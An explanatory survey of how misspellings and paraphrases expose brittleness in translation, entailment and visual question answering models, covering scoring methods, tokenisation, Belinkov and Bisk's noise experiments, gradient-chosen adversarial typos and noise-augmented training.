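# Typos and Paraphrases as Tests of Machine Translation, Textual Entailment and Visual Question Answering

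## What do translation, entailment and visual question answering systems do, and when is one brittle?

Machine translation, textual entailment and visual question answering are three standard tasks in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. By the middle of the 2010s, researchers mostly approached all three with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting numerical weights to fit a large set of examples. In 2017 and 2018, several groups took networks with good test scores and slightly altered the test inputs, misspelling words for the translation systems and rewording sentences for the other two. Many outputs became wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, call a model brittle when its predictions differ for inputs that are extremely similar in meaning.

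### Three tasks and how researchers score them

A neural machine translation system learns from sentences paired with their translations. A system trained to translate English into German should turn "solar system" into "Sonnensystem". In the common design of the period, an encoder network turns the source sentence into a series of vectors, and a decoder network produces the translation piece by piece. Each piece depends on the pieces before it and on a weighted mix of the encoder's vectors.

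Most translation studies report BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output overlaps with a reference translation written by a person. The calculation takes the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, then the share of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences, and combines these four shares, $p_1$ to $p_4$:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

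Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference, so the middle factor penalises outputs that are too short. Suppose the reference is "the dog is sleeping on the sofa" and a system produces "the dog sleeps on the sofa". Five of its six words match, as do three of its five word pairs, one of its four triples and none of its three four-word sequences. The score on this sentence alone is zero, even though the translation is good. Researchers therefore add up the counts over a whole test set, but BLEU still measures shared wording and reflects meaning only indirectly.

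The BLEU score also depends on how each team splits and normalises the reference text. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between commonly used configurations and concluded that scores from different papers are not directly comparable. A fall in BLEU measured with the same system, test set and scoring method is much safer to interpret than a gap between two papers' scores.

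Textual entailment, also called natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) probably follows from another (the premise). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport", which five annotators all labelled as entailment. The corpus also has the labels contradiction and neutral, where neutral means that the hypothesis may or may not be true. Other datasets merge these two into "not entailed". Systems are scored by accuracy, the share of pairs they label correctly. The correct label is a majority vote, and in the part of the corpus that Bowman and colleagues had checked, individual annotators agreed with it 89% of the time.

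In visual question answering the input is an image together with a written question about it, and the output is a short answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the task in its open-ended form, with any question and any answer allowed. For a photograph with a tray in it, the question might be "What color is the tray?" and the answer "pink". Accuracy is again the usual score, but open answers make it awkward to compute: the survey *Visual question answering* (2025) gives the case of a system that answers "dog" where the dataset has "dogs" and loses the point. Many datasets therefore collect answers from ten people per question and give a system's answer the credit

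$$\min(n/3,\ 1)$$

where $n$ is the number of people who gave that same answer. An answer shared with two of the ten earns two thirds of a point, and one shared with three or more earns a full point. When a system only has to pick from a list, as in the one that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, plain accuracy is enough.

None of these scores measures the effect of rewording. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on models that combine vision and language, reports that researchers measure performance under rephrased questions but have not yet standardised those measures.

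### How text enters a model

A neural network works on numbers, so software first splits each sentence into units from a fixed list and replaces each unit with a vector. The choice of unit determines how a typo changes the input.

A model that uses whole words as units has a finite vocabulary, which can't cover all of a language. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) puts the typical vocabulary of translation models at 30,000 to 50,000 words. For any word outside that vocabulary, whether a rare compound, a surname or a misspelling, the model needs a substitute such as a dictionary look-up or a generic "unknown word" symbol. If the units are single characters, hardly anything is unknown, but sequences become long. A compromise is to keep words as the units and compute each word's vector from its letters.

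Sennrich and colleagues proposed subword units, frequent strings of characters that are often shorter than a word. To find them, they adapted a compression algorithm called byte pair encoding. Their version starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in the training text into a new unit, for a number of rounds that the researcher chooses. Common words end up as one unit and rare ones as several. Their toy example has four training words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The algorithm joins "r" with the end-of-word mark, then "l" with "o", then "lo" with "w", and then "e" with the final "r". It can then split the unseen word "lower" into two units it has already learned, "low" and "er".

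If two letters in "lower" are swapped to give "loewr", the same four merges produce "lo", "e", "w" and "r", because "lo" is no longer next to "w" and "e" is no longer next to the final "r". A reader sees a typo, but the network receives a different and longer sequence of units.

### How researchers alter the input

Studies of misspelling use two kinds of errors, natural and synthetic noise. Natural noise consists of spelling errors that people have made. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected such errors from sources including Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays, then replaced every correct word for which they had a recorded error. Synthetic noise is generated by a rule, such as swapping two neighbouring letters ("noise" becomes "nosie") or replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key ("noise" becomes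 "noide"). Rules can generate any number of errors in any language, but the errors may not be ones that people make.

Rewording is harder to automate, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. A paraphrase has different wording but the same meaning for the task at hand. Back-translation is the usual way to produce paraphrases in bulk. A program translates a sentence into another language and then back again, and because most meanings have several acceptable wordings, the result often differs from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues sent English sentences through Portuguese and French, which produced pairs such as "Where are the men?" and "Where are the males?". Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, started from a corpus that paired Czech sentences with English ones. They paired machine translations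 of the Czech sentences with the existing English to get more than 50 million paraphrase pairs, then used these to train a separate network that rewrites a sentence into a requested grammatical structure. They trained this network because plain back-translation tends to replace words but keep the sentence structure, so it tests only part of the variety that real writers produce.

Any of these alterations can expose one of two opposite faults, which Jia and Liang (2017) distinguished in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. A system is oversensitive if its output changes when the input changes but its meaning does not. It is overstable if its output stays the same when a small change to the input alters the meaning, as when it treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same statement. Niu and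 Bansal (2018) used both faults to design tests for dialogue systems in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. A system should give the same response when "She bought a bike" becomes "She purchased a bicycle", but a different one when "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee".

Typos and paraphrases test for oversensitivity, and a good result on them means little by itself. A program that answers "yes" to everything never changes its answer when a question is reworded. Niu and Bansal found a less extreme case in DynoNet, a network built for a game in which two agents compare private databases through conversation. The alterations that had worked on their other dialogue models had no effect on it. After further tests, they concluded that it used only the names of database entries from the other agent's messages.

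Test results also depend on whether a researcher picks an alteration at random or tries many candidates and keeps one that causes an error. Alterations found by searching in this way are usually called adversarial examples. The search is "white-box" if it uses the model's internal weights and "black-box" if it uses only the outputs. Jia and Liang tried both random choice and search on systems that answer questions about a paragraph. They added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph, taken from a small set that people had approved. They either picked the sentence at random or used the one that made the answer worst. BiDAF, a well-known system, scored 75.5 on the original paragraphs (on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer), 45.7 with a random distractor and 34.3 with the worst one.

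People did the same exercise. Their score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random distractor, and to 79.5 under the worst-case rule. Jia and Liang attribute most of that second drop to ordinary slips, because if people have up to five chances to make a mistake and only the worst result counts, their score falls even if the distractors do nothing. If each rewording had a 10% chance of causing an error, independently of the others, at least one of ten rewordings would cause an error 65% of the time. Real errors cluster on the same difficult inputs, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a failure found by searching shows how bad things can get, not how often a typical user would run into trouble.

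### How researchers count the failures

The obvious measure of brittleness, the difference between accuracy on the original inputs and accuracy on the altered ones, can miss most of the answers that change, because answers that become wrong are offset by answers that become right. Suppose that paraphrasing 1,000 entailment pairs with two possible labels turns 40 right answers wrong and 35 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only 0.5 percentage points, which looks like noise, but the system changed its answer on 75 pairs, or 7.5%, although nothing relevant about them had changed.

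Because of this cancelling, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, report the prediction change rate, which is the share of altered inputs on which the prediction differs from the prediction on the original, whether or not either is right. They argue that a robust model should keep even a wrong answer when only the wording changes. That is reasonable if the question is whether the model treats equivalent sentences as equivalent. Someone who just wants correct answers will care more about the 40 than about the 35.

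Ribeiro and colleagues count only the 40. Their induced error rate is the share of correctly answered inputs that the model gets wrong after a given alteration. Iyyer and colleagues measure a worst-case failure rate. They generate paraphrases of each input from ten grammatical templates, and call an example "broken" if the model was right on the original and wrong on at least one paraphrase.

To apply all the measures to the same system, suppose that it originally got 800 of the 1,000 pairs right, and that a second paraphrase of every pair causes it to get 25 wrong that it still got right after the first.

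| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | Right answers lost, minus right answers gained | All 1,000 pairs | 0.5 points |
| Prediction change rate | Changed verdicts, first paraphrase | All 1,000 pairs | 7.5% |
| Induced error rate | Right answers lost, first paraphrase | 800 right at the start | 5.0% |
| Worst-case failure rate | Right answers lost on either paraphrase | 800 right at the start | 8.1% |

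One study could therefore report 5% and another 8.1% for the same system with the same weakness. Using ten paraphrases instead of two could only raise the 8.1% or leave it unchanged.

Smaller differences in how the rates are calculated also matter. Ribeiro and colleagues divide by all correctly answered inputs, including those that a rewording rule does not change, so a rule that applies to few sentences gets a low rate even if it makes the model answer most of them wrongly. Iyyer and colleagues describe their figures as percentages of held-out examples. If that includes examples the model already had wrong, the same failures give a lower percentage than they would as a share of the correct answers. The number of labels also has an effect, because a model choosing among three labels can switch from one wrong label to another, which raises the prediction change rate without changing accuracy.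 With only two labels, every changed prediction makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

These rates are not much use for translation, because a slightly different source sentence nearly always yields a slightly different translation, and many of the differences are harmless. Studies of typos instead compare BLEU scores on clean and misspelt text.

### Why a high score can coexist with brittleness

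All the ordinary scores come from held-out data, examples that researchers keep out of training so that a model cannot succeed by memorising them. Testing on held-out data does little to reveal brittleness because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, test data usually come from the same process as training data.

To build their corpus, for example, Bowman and colleagues gave about 2,500 online workers captions of photographs. For each caption, the workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The team then divided the pairs into some 550,000 for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing, with no caption from the main caption collection appearing in more than one part. But all three parts came from the same pool of writers, who followed the same instructions. Their sentences cluster around seven words,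 and the spelling is largely correct. A model can therefore do very well on the test without handling misspelt words or unusual phrasing.

A system can also score well by relying on regularities in the writing instead of the skill being tested. Jia and Liang observe that a model can do well on average with superficial cues that happen to be predictive most of the time. Bowman and colleagues built a simple entailment classifier that used only features such as the difference in length between the two sentences, the words they share, and which words and word pairs occur in the hypothesis. It reached 78.2% accuracy on the test pairs, where guessing among three equally common labels would give about 33%. A paraphrase can change all of those features without changing the meaning of the pair.

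## How much do typos harm neural machine translation?

Belinkov and Bisk (ICLR 2018) added spelling errors to the test sentences of translation systems and measured how far the BLEU score fell. When 40% to 51% of the words contained real human errors, every system's score fell by more than half. Some kinds of synthetic noise reduced the score almost to zero. Hardly anyone misspells half their words, though, and later experiments with lighter noise found smaller losses, often around 0.6 BLEU points for each 1% of words misspelt.

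### The systems and the errors

Belinkov and Bisk chose three systems that split text into different units. Nematus, a toolkit behind some of the best entries in translation competitions, uses subword units. char2char uses single characters in both the source and the translation. charCNN uses words, but computes each word's vector with a convolutional network that matches patterns across stretches of six letters. Belinkov and Bisk used Nematus and char2char models that other teams had already trained for German and Czech, and trained charCNN themselves on transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech. The systems had to translate about 800 to 1,400 test sentences per language into English, also taken from TED talks.

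They tried four kinds of synthetic noise, one at a time:

| Noise | Rule | "noise" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring letters, but keep the first and last letters in place | nosie |
| Middle scramble | Shuffle all the letters except the first and last | nisoe |
| Full scramble | Shuffle all the letters | iones |
| Keyboard typo | Replace one letter with one from an adjacent key | noide |

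The swap and the middle scramble applied only to words of at least four letters, while the full scramble and the keyboard typo applied to words of any length.

Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelt sentences with reference translations, so they created natural noise by inserting recorded human errors. The French errors, all from Wikipedia, were mostly wrong accents, confused homophones and wrong verb forms. The German errors came from Wikipedia and learners' texts, and the Czech errors came only from learners' essays. If a word had several recorded misspellings, a program chose one at random. Typical German replacements are "erfaren" for "erfahren" and "nichst" for "nichts".

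The collections had errors for 65,156 French words but only 1,344 German ones. The program could still replace 40% of the words in the German test set, because a small number of common words make up much of any text. It could replace only about 25% of the German words longer than four letters.

### What happened to the scores

These are the BLEU scores on clean text and under four of the five kinds of noise:

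| Source language | System | Clean | Swap | Keyboard typo | Full scramble | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 | 17.42 |
| German | charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| German | char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| German | Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |
| Czech | charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 1.50 | 10.20 |
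| Czech | char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 2.88 | 0.25 | 11.42 |
| Czech | Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 0.66 | 11.88 |

Scores on clean text poorly predicted how much typos would harm a system. In German, Nematus and charCNN scored almost the same on clean text, but with one keyboard typo per word charCNN scored about ten times as high. Natural errors lowered scores less than synthetic ones, but they also altered far fewer words, so the table doesn't show which kind does more harm per word.

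The middle scramble did about as much damage as the swap. On French, charCNN scored 9.71 points after the scramble and 10.52 after swaps. On Czech, all three systems scored slightly higher with the inner letters fully shuffled than with two of them swapped. Apparently a single swap is often enough to make a word useless to these systems, so further shuffling does little more harm.

To illustrate what a BLEU score of 3 or 4 means, Belinkov and Bisk also showed how the systems translated one scrambled sentence. It is the German version of a text that has long circulated online, which claims, citing a Cambridge study, that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in place. The text's own words are scrambled this way. A native German speaker who had never seen it translated it without trouble. The output of char2char was grammatical but had nothing to do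 with the source: "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten", followed by more of the same. Nematus copied most of the scrambled German into its output. charCNN translated the middle of the sentence as "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

A fluent mistranslation, such as the one about crude oil, is worse in a longer document than a string of scrambled German. Readers can see at once that the scrambled text is a failed translation, but those who don't know German may have no way to tell which fluent sentences to distrust.

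### Google Translate and spell-checking

Belinkov and Bisk used Google Translate to test whether research systems are unusually fragile and whether running a spell-checker first would help. They submitted the test sentences clean, with natural errors, and with natural errors but run through Google's spell-checker first. They accepted the checker's first suggestion for every mistake it flagged.

| Source language | Clean | Natural errors | Natural errors, spell-checked |
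|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The commercial system lost about as much as the others. Spell-checking recovered about a third of the loss in German and less than a fifth in French, but in Czech it made the translations slightly worse. Belinkov and Bisk attribute the Czech result to the language's many inflected forms. The checker often offered a long list of candidates, and choosing the right one would probably have required a good model of the grammar. Some of the French errors are misplaced homophones, which are correctly spelt words, so a checker can detect them only from context.

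The test always took the spell-checker's first suggestion, which is a crude method, and a person choosing from the list would do better. It resembles an automatic pipeline in which nobody reads the text between checking and translation. The text was also very difficult to correct, because the neighbouring words that might have helped to identify a correction were often misspelt too.

### What lighter noise does

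Belinkov and Bisk also tested Nematus and char2char with only some of the German words altered, by scrambling, swaps or natural errors. They plotted BLEU against the percentage of words altered and concluded that even small amounts of noise cause substantial drops. Two later studies measured this effect with natural errors of the same kind. Both used Transformers, a network design that had by then largely replaced the older ones. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) used TED talks and a system that, like charCNN, computes word vectors from letters. *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Passban, Saladi and Liu, 2020) used a much larger training corpus of 4.5 million sentence pairs and compared several input units on news text.

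The scores below are for German-to-English translation by systems trained on text without added errors. The two teams used different test sets, so only the changes within a column are meaningful.

| German words misspelt | Karpukhin and colleagues, vectors from letters | Passban and colleagues, subword units | Passban and colleagues, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.20 | 28.04 | 26.59 |
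| 2.4% | 32.73 | | |
| 5% | | 24.87 | 25.01 |
| About 10% | 27.93 | 21.61 | 22.73 |
| 20% | | 16.11 | 19.42 |
| 30% | | 11.48 | 15.93 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | | |

Translation quality falls fairly steadily, starting with the first few errors. The letter-based system and the subword system both lose around 0.6 of a point for each 1% of words misspelt, and the character system loses a little under 0.4.

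Part of the decline comes from how BLEU works. Suppose that a share $s$ of the source words is misspelt, that each misspelling spoils exactly one word of the translation, and that the rest stays as it was. A matching sequence of $n$ words then survives only if none of its words is spoilt, which happens with probability $(1-s)^n$ if the errors fall independently. BLEU takes the fourth root of the product of the four shares $p_1$ to $p_4$, so the score shrinks by the factor

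$$(1-s)^{(1+2+3+4)/4} = (1-s)^{2.5}$$

When 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the words are misspelt, this predicts that the score will fall by 12%, 23%, 43% and 59%. The score of the subword system that Passban and colleagues tested fell by 11%, 23%, 43% and 59%.

The agreement is closer than one would expect from such a rough calculation, and it doesn't prove that each typo spoiled one word. Some misspelt words were probably translated correctly while others garbled a whole clause, and these effects could average out. But if every typo had made the system lose track of the sentence, its score would have been much lower. Some designs do lose more than the formula predicts. With English as the source and whole words as units, misspelling 5% of the words lowered one system's score by 22%.

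In Belinkov and Bisk's German test, natural errors replaced 40% of the words. The formula predicts a loss of 72% for this test, and their three systems lost between 58% and 69%. The very low scores are therefore mostly due to the number of misspelt words, and are compatible with a system that does no worse than lose those words. This is still a failure, because German readers have no trouble with "erfaren", but it is less mysterious than the scrambled Cambridge sentence suggests.

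Corpora of language learners' writing already contain errors, so researchers don't have to choose an error density. *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers* (2018) reports that a system trained on clean text scored 3.1 BLEU points lower on learners' sentences as written than on the corrected versions. The errors in such texts include grammar as well as spelling. *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT* (2019) found that the share of sentences whose translation is completely unaffected by errors more than halves with each additional error. A later general-purpose model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, lost less at a low noise level, dropping 0.73 points from Chinese to English at 5% noise, according to *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (2023).

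### An earlier test with random letters

Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) found this weakness a few months before Belinkov and Bisk. In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, they altered German news sentences and compared a system that used subword units with one that computed word vectors from characters. In their main conditions, each letter had a 5% chance of swapping with its neighbour or of turning into a random character. Even a 5% chance per letter puts a random character in about a quarter of six-letter words.

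| Noise | Subword units | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| Swaps, 5% per letter | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| Random characters, 5% per letter | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| Inner letters scrambled in all words | 3.6 | 5.4 |

The subword system was slightly better on clean text and clearly worse on everything else. Passban and colleagues found the same trade-off with natural errors. The trade-off is less consistent in Belinkov and Bisk's scores, because Nematus did slightly better on natural Czech errors than the two systems with direct access to letters.

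Swapping letters can also turn a word into a different real word, as in an example Heigold and colleagues give from Google Translate in February 2017. In a customer's complaint about a restaurant bill, "on the menu" became "no the mneu" and "on my receipt" became "no my receipt". The German translation used "nicht" ("not") in both places, so it said the customer had bought a meal "not the Mneu". An English reader can tell from the context that "no" should be "on".

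In the same sentence, a swap turned $10.74 into $1.074, and Heigold and colleagues concede that an experienced reader probably could not recover the original figure. They argue that a translation should preserve the intended content, and so reject the objection that a faithful translation of corrupted text should be corrupted too. Their view seems right for someone who wants to know what a customer is complaining about, but it means that a test is fair only to the extent that the intended content can still be recovered.

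### Typos chosen with access to the model

All of these errors were random or came from a list. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, asked how much more harm an attacker could do with access to the model's weights. They used the same collection of TED talks and a charCNN system.

Their method relies on the loss $J$, a number that rises as the model assigns a lower probability to the correct translation. The model receives each letter as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that letter's place. The effect of replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ at some position is then approximately

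$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a}$$

where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the entries for the two letters at that position. One forward and one backward pass through the network give these derivatives for every position and every letter. A program can therefore rank all possible replacements without trying them one by one. Similar estimates cover insertions, deletions and swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues excluded any change that produced another word in the vocabulary, because a system should respond to a real word by translating it.

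When the attacker altered every word once, this knowledge made little difference. Replacing letters at random cut the German BLEU score from about 32 to 6.87, and choosing the best letters cut it to 4.50. Random swaps lowered the score as much as chosen ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the drop in BLEU is a poor way to compare attacks on a system this brittle.

Access to the weights matters much more when the aim is to change one particular word and leave the rest of the translation alone. In successful attempts to remove a chosen word from the English translation of a German sentence, the informed attacker needed 1.9 character changes on average and the random one 6.5. In one example, changing "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" changed the woman's name in the translation from "Augustine" to "Rutgers". In another, changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" made the translation describe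 a man as a "psychopath" instead of a therapist.

Forcing a word into the translation was much harder when the model gave it a low probability. Attacks succeeded less than a tenth as often with the model's hundredth choice as with its second. To force in an unlikely word, one attack replaced "Wettbewerb", the German for "competition", with "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". No reader could make sense of that string, so mistranslating it is not evidence of oversensitivity, and the "Auguste" case is a much fairer test.

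Serious mistranslations can happen without an attacker. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2017 incident in which Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had confused the word with another that differs by one character. An error like this would not visibly change a BLEU score computed over thousands of sentences.

### Typos in text from the internet

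Michel and Neubig (2018), in *MTNT*, tested machine translation on everyday writing. They collected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese and commissioned professional translations of them. They then tested ordinary subword systems they had trained on standard corpora, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament. From English to French, the system scored 33.52 on a standard news test and 21.77 on the Reddit comments. From French to English, the scores were 28.93 and 23.27.

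Misspellings can explain only a small part of this gap. An automatic checker found 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words in the English comments, about ten times the rate in the news test but far below any rate in Belinkov and Bisk's experiments. At that rate, the calculation above predicts a loss of about 5%, or just under two points out of 33. The actual gap is nearly twelve points. Some of it may come from differences in the two test sets' subject matter and reference translations. The comments also contain slang, dialect, emojis, missing words and switches between languages. To select unusual comments, Michel and Neubig kept only those that a language model trained on clean text rated as improbable, so an average Reddit comment is probably easier to translate.

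Karpukhin and colleagues took a similar view of this corpus, and suspect that misspellings account for relatively little of the difference between social media and standard text. One of Michel and Neubig's French examples means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?" It is colloquial, but every word is spelt correctly. Their system's translation begins "I do not know what is going on in the metro". Errors in training data are a different problem. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) found that adding raw web text to a German-English training corpus lowered translation quality by 9.9 BLEU points.

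## Why does a wrong letter matter so much, and does training on misspelt text help?

A typo does so much harm because it replaces a familiar unit of input with units that rarely or never occurred in training. Training on misspelt text helps, but mainly with errors like those in the training text. Belinkov and Bisk found that training on artificial errors gave almost no improvement on human ones. Karpukhin and colleagues later recovered up to half of the lost quality by using a milder and broader mix of artificial errors.

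### From a typo to a wrong translation

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared how the software of several existing models splits the word "doctor" and the typo "doctro". GPT-4o's software keeps "doctor" as a single unit but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama-3.2's splits the typo into "do", "ct" and "ro". Training adjusts each unit's vector according to the texts in which that unit occurs, so only the training text can link the vectors for "do", "ct" and "ro" to the vector for "doctor".

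Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 units, depending on the software, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. But these counts exaggerate the damage done by a wrong character. When both kinds of edit changed the same number of units, a word edit moved the network's representation of the sentence about three times as far as a character edit. The pieces of a misspelt word evidently keep some of its meaning.

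Rare subword units carry very little of a word's meaning. Byte pair encoding always splits a given word in the same way and leaves common words whole, so many units hardly ever occur on their own. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, examined the vectors of an English-to-French system trained on 4 million sentence pairs. The nearest neighbours of the unit "withdra" included "aimed", "molecules" and "publishers". If a typo in "withdrawal" leaves "withdra" as a separate unit, the network gets almost no information about the word's meaning.

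Systems that take letters as input have a similar problem. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that an error can radically change a word's encoding by breaking up the letter patterns that filters such as charCNN's detect. An eight-letter word contains three six-letter sequences, and a wrong letter near the middle falls within all three.

The decoder still produces output from the altered vectors. In February 2018, Belinkov and Bisk retrieved Google Translate's version of the scrambled Cambridge sentence, which includes "Reiehnfogle is advancing the boulders in a Wrot". The system copied the scrambled words for "order" and "word" and translated the one for "letters" as "boulders".

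Copying is a sensible response to many unfamiliar strings, because names often stay the same in translation. "Boulders" looks like a guess from a partial match. In a third kind of failure, char2char kept repeating a phrase about Cambridge. When the source vectors give little information, the decoder probably relies on its own earlier output and produces whatever English usually follows it. This explanation fits the design of the systems, but Belinkov and Bisk did not trace the failures inside the decoder.

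### Averaging the letters

The three systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested all depend on the order of letters. To remove this dependence, they built a fourth, meanChar, which represents a word of $n$ letters by the average of its letter vectors:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th letter. The average does not depend on the order of the letters, so meanChar translates scrambled text exactly as it translates clean text. It also cannot distinguish "chien" (dog) from "niche" (kennel), because the two French words contain the same letters.

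On clean text, meanChar scored 34.26 BLEU points in French and 27.53 in German, which is 8.3 and 7.3 points below charCNN. In Czech it scored only 3.73, against 25.99 for charCNN. Belinkov and Bisk suspect that Czech's more complex word forms caused this. meanChar is still the better choice for fully scrambled French and German text, where charCNN scored below 2.

Averaging does not protect against errors that change which letters a word contains. If a typo replaces letter $a$ with letter $b$, the average moves by $(e_b - e_a)/n$, and a missing letter shifts it too. On keyboard typos, meanChar scored 4.27 in French and 3.34 in German, about half of charCNN's scores. On natural errors, it scored 12.58 in French and 9.41 in German, also worse than charCNN.

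Belinkov and Bisk then trained meanChar on misspelt text, but the results were erratic. Training on keyboard typos raised its French score on such typos to 29.75. In German, the same training raised the score on typos to only 8.84 and lowered the score on clean text to 10.04. An average of a word's letters seems to hold too little information for a network to learn many misspellings of each word.

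### Training on one kind of error or several

Training charCNN on misspelt text worked much better. Belinkov and Bisk replaced its training sentences with altered copies and kept the correct translations. To mix kinds of noise, they picked one at random for each sentence. These are the German scores. The average also includes a test with scrambled inner letters.

| Noise in training | Clean | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Natural | Average |
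|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 | |
| Swap | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 | 19.47 |
| Full scramble | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 | 25.31 |
| Keyboard typo | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 | 16.62 |
| Natural | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 | 13.34 |
| Scramble and keyboard | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 | 28.89 |
| Scramble, keyboard and natural | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 | 30.70 |

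A system trained on one kind of noise translates that kind almost as well as an ordinary system translates clean text, but the benefit barely carries over to other kinds. Training on fully scrambled words helps with swapped letters, which are a mild form of scrambling, but not the other way round. Training on scrambled words even lowered the score on keyboard typos from 6.40 to 3.00.

Training on a mixture of all three kinds of noise gives the best average score, 30.70, although it is not the best on any single kind of synthetic noise. It lowers the score on clean text by 3.5 points for German, 5.6 for French and 4.7 for Czech. The trained system translated the Cambridge sentence as "it doesn't matter which technology in a word is going to get the letters", which is still wrong but is about the right subject.

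The score of 34.59 on natural errors is less impressive than it looks, because the training and test errors came from the same list of about 3,400 German misspellings. A network can do well by learning the list. The score on clean text dropped to 25.79 because Belinkov and Bisk replaced every listed word with an error, so this network was never trained on the correct spellings of those words.

### What the filters learned

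It is odd that charCNN can learn to translate scrambled words at all, since its filters are supposed to respond to letter order. Belinkov and Bisk suspected that some filters had stopped doing so. A filter that gives equal weight to all six positions simply adds up the letters in its window, much as meanChar does. They therefore measured how much the weights vary across the six positions. For each of the 25 numbers in a letter's vector, they averaged this variance over all 1,000 filters:

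$$V_d = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{f=1}^{1000} \operatorname{Var}_{i=1,\dots,6}\left(w_{f,i,d}\right)$$

Here $w_{f,i,d}$ is the weight that filter $f$ gives to number $d$ of the letter in position $i$. A $V_d$ near zero means the filters mostly ignore order.

The variances were by far the smallest after training on scrambled words, large after training on keyboard typos or natural errors, and in between for the mixture. The network trained on scrambled words had therefore learned to do something close to meanChar's averaging of letters. It still scored 33.65 on clean German text, about six points more than meanChar, probably because a thousand filters preserve more information about a set of letters than a single average does.

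Belinkov and Bisk also proposed that different filters in the mixed network specialise in different kinds of noise. The measurement is compatible with this but cannot confirm it, because an intermediate average could come from some filters that ignore order and others that depend on it, or from filters that all depend on it moderately.

### Why synthetic errors did not prepare the system for human ones

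Networks trained only on synthetic noise scored between 13.37 and 15.59 on natural German errors, while the network trained on clean text scored 14.02. To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk classified about 40 of the German errors by hand. About 34% were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" and "Tud" for "Tut". Another 32% were omitted letters, as in "Babysiter" and "Hausschue". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and inserted letters. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but the synthetic noise has no counterpart to either main group. Swaps and scrambles keep all the letters of a word, and a keyboard typo keeps its length.

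Karpukhin and colleagues left 60% of the words in the training text unchanged and divided the rest equally among four kinds of error: a deleted letter, an inserted letter, a replaced letter or two swapped letters. They also drew new errors each time the network went through the training text, whereas Belinkov and Bisk had used one fixed copy. All the errors in the test sentences were made by people, although the training text contained no human errors.

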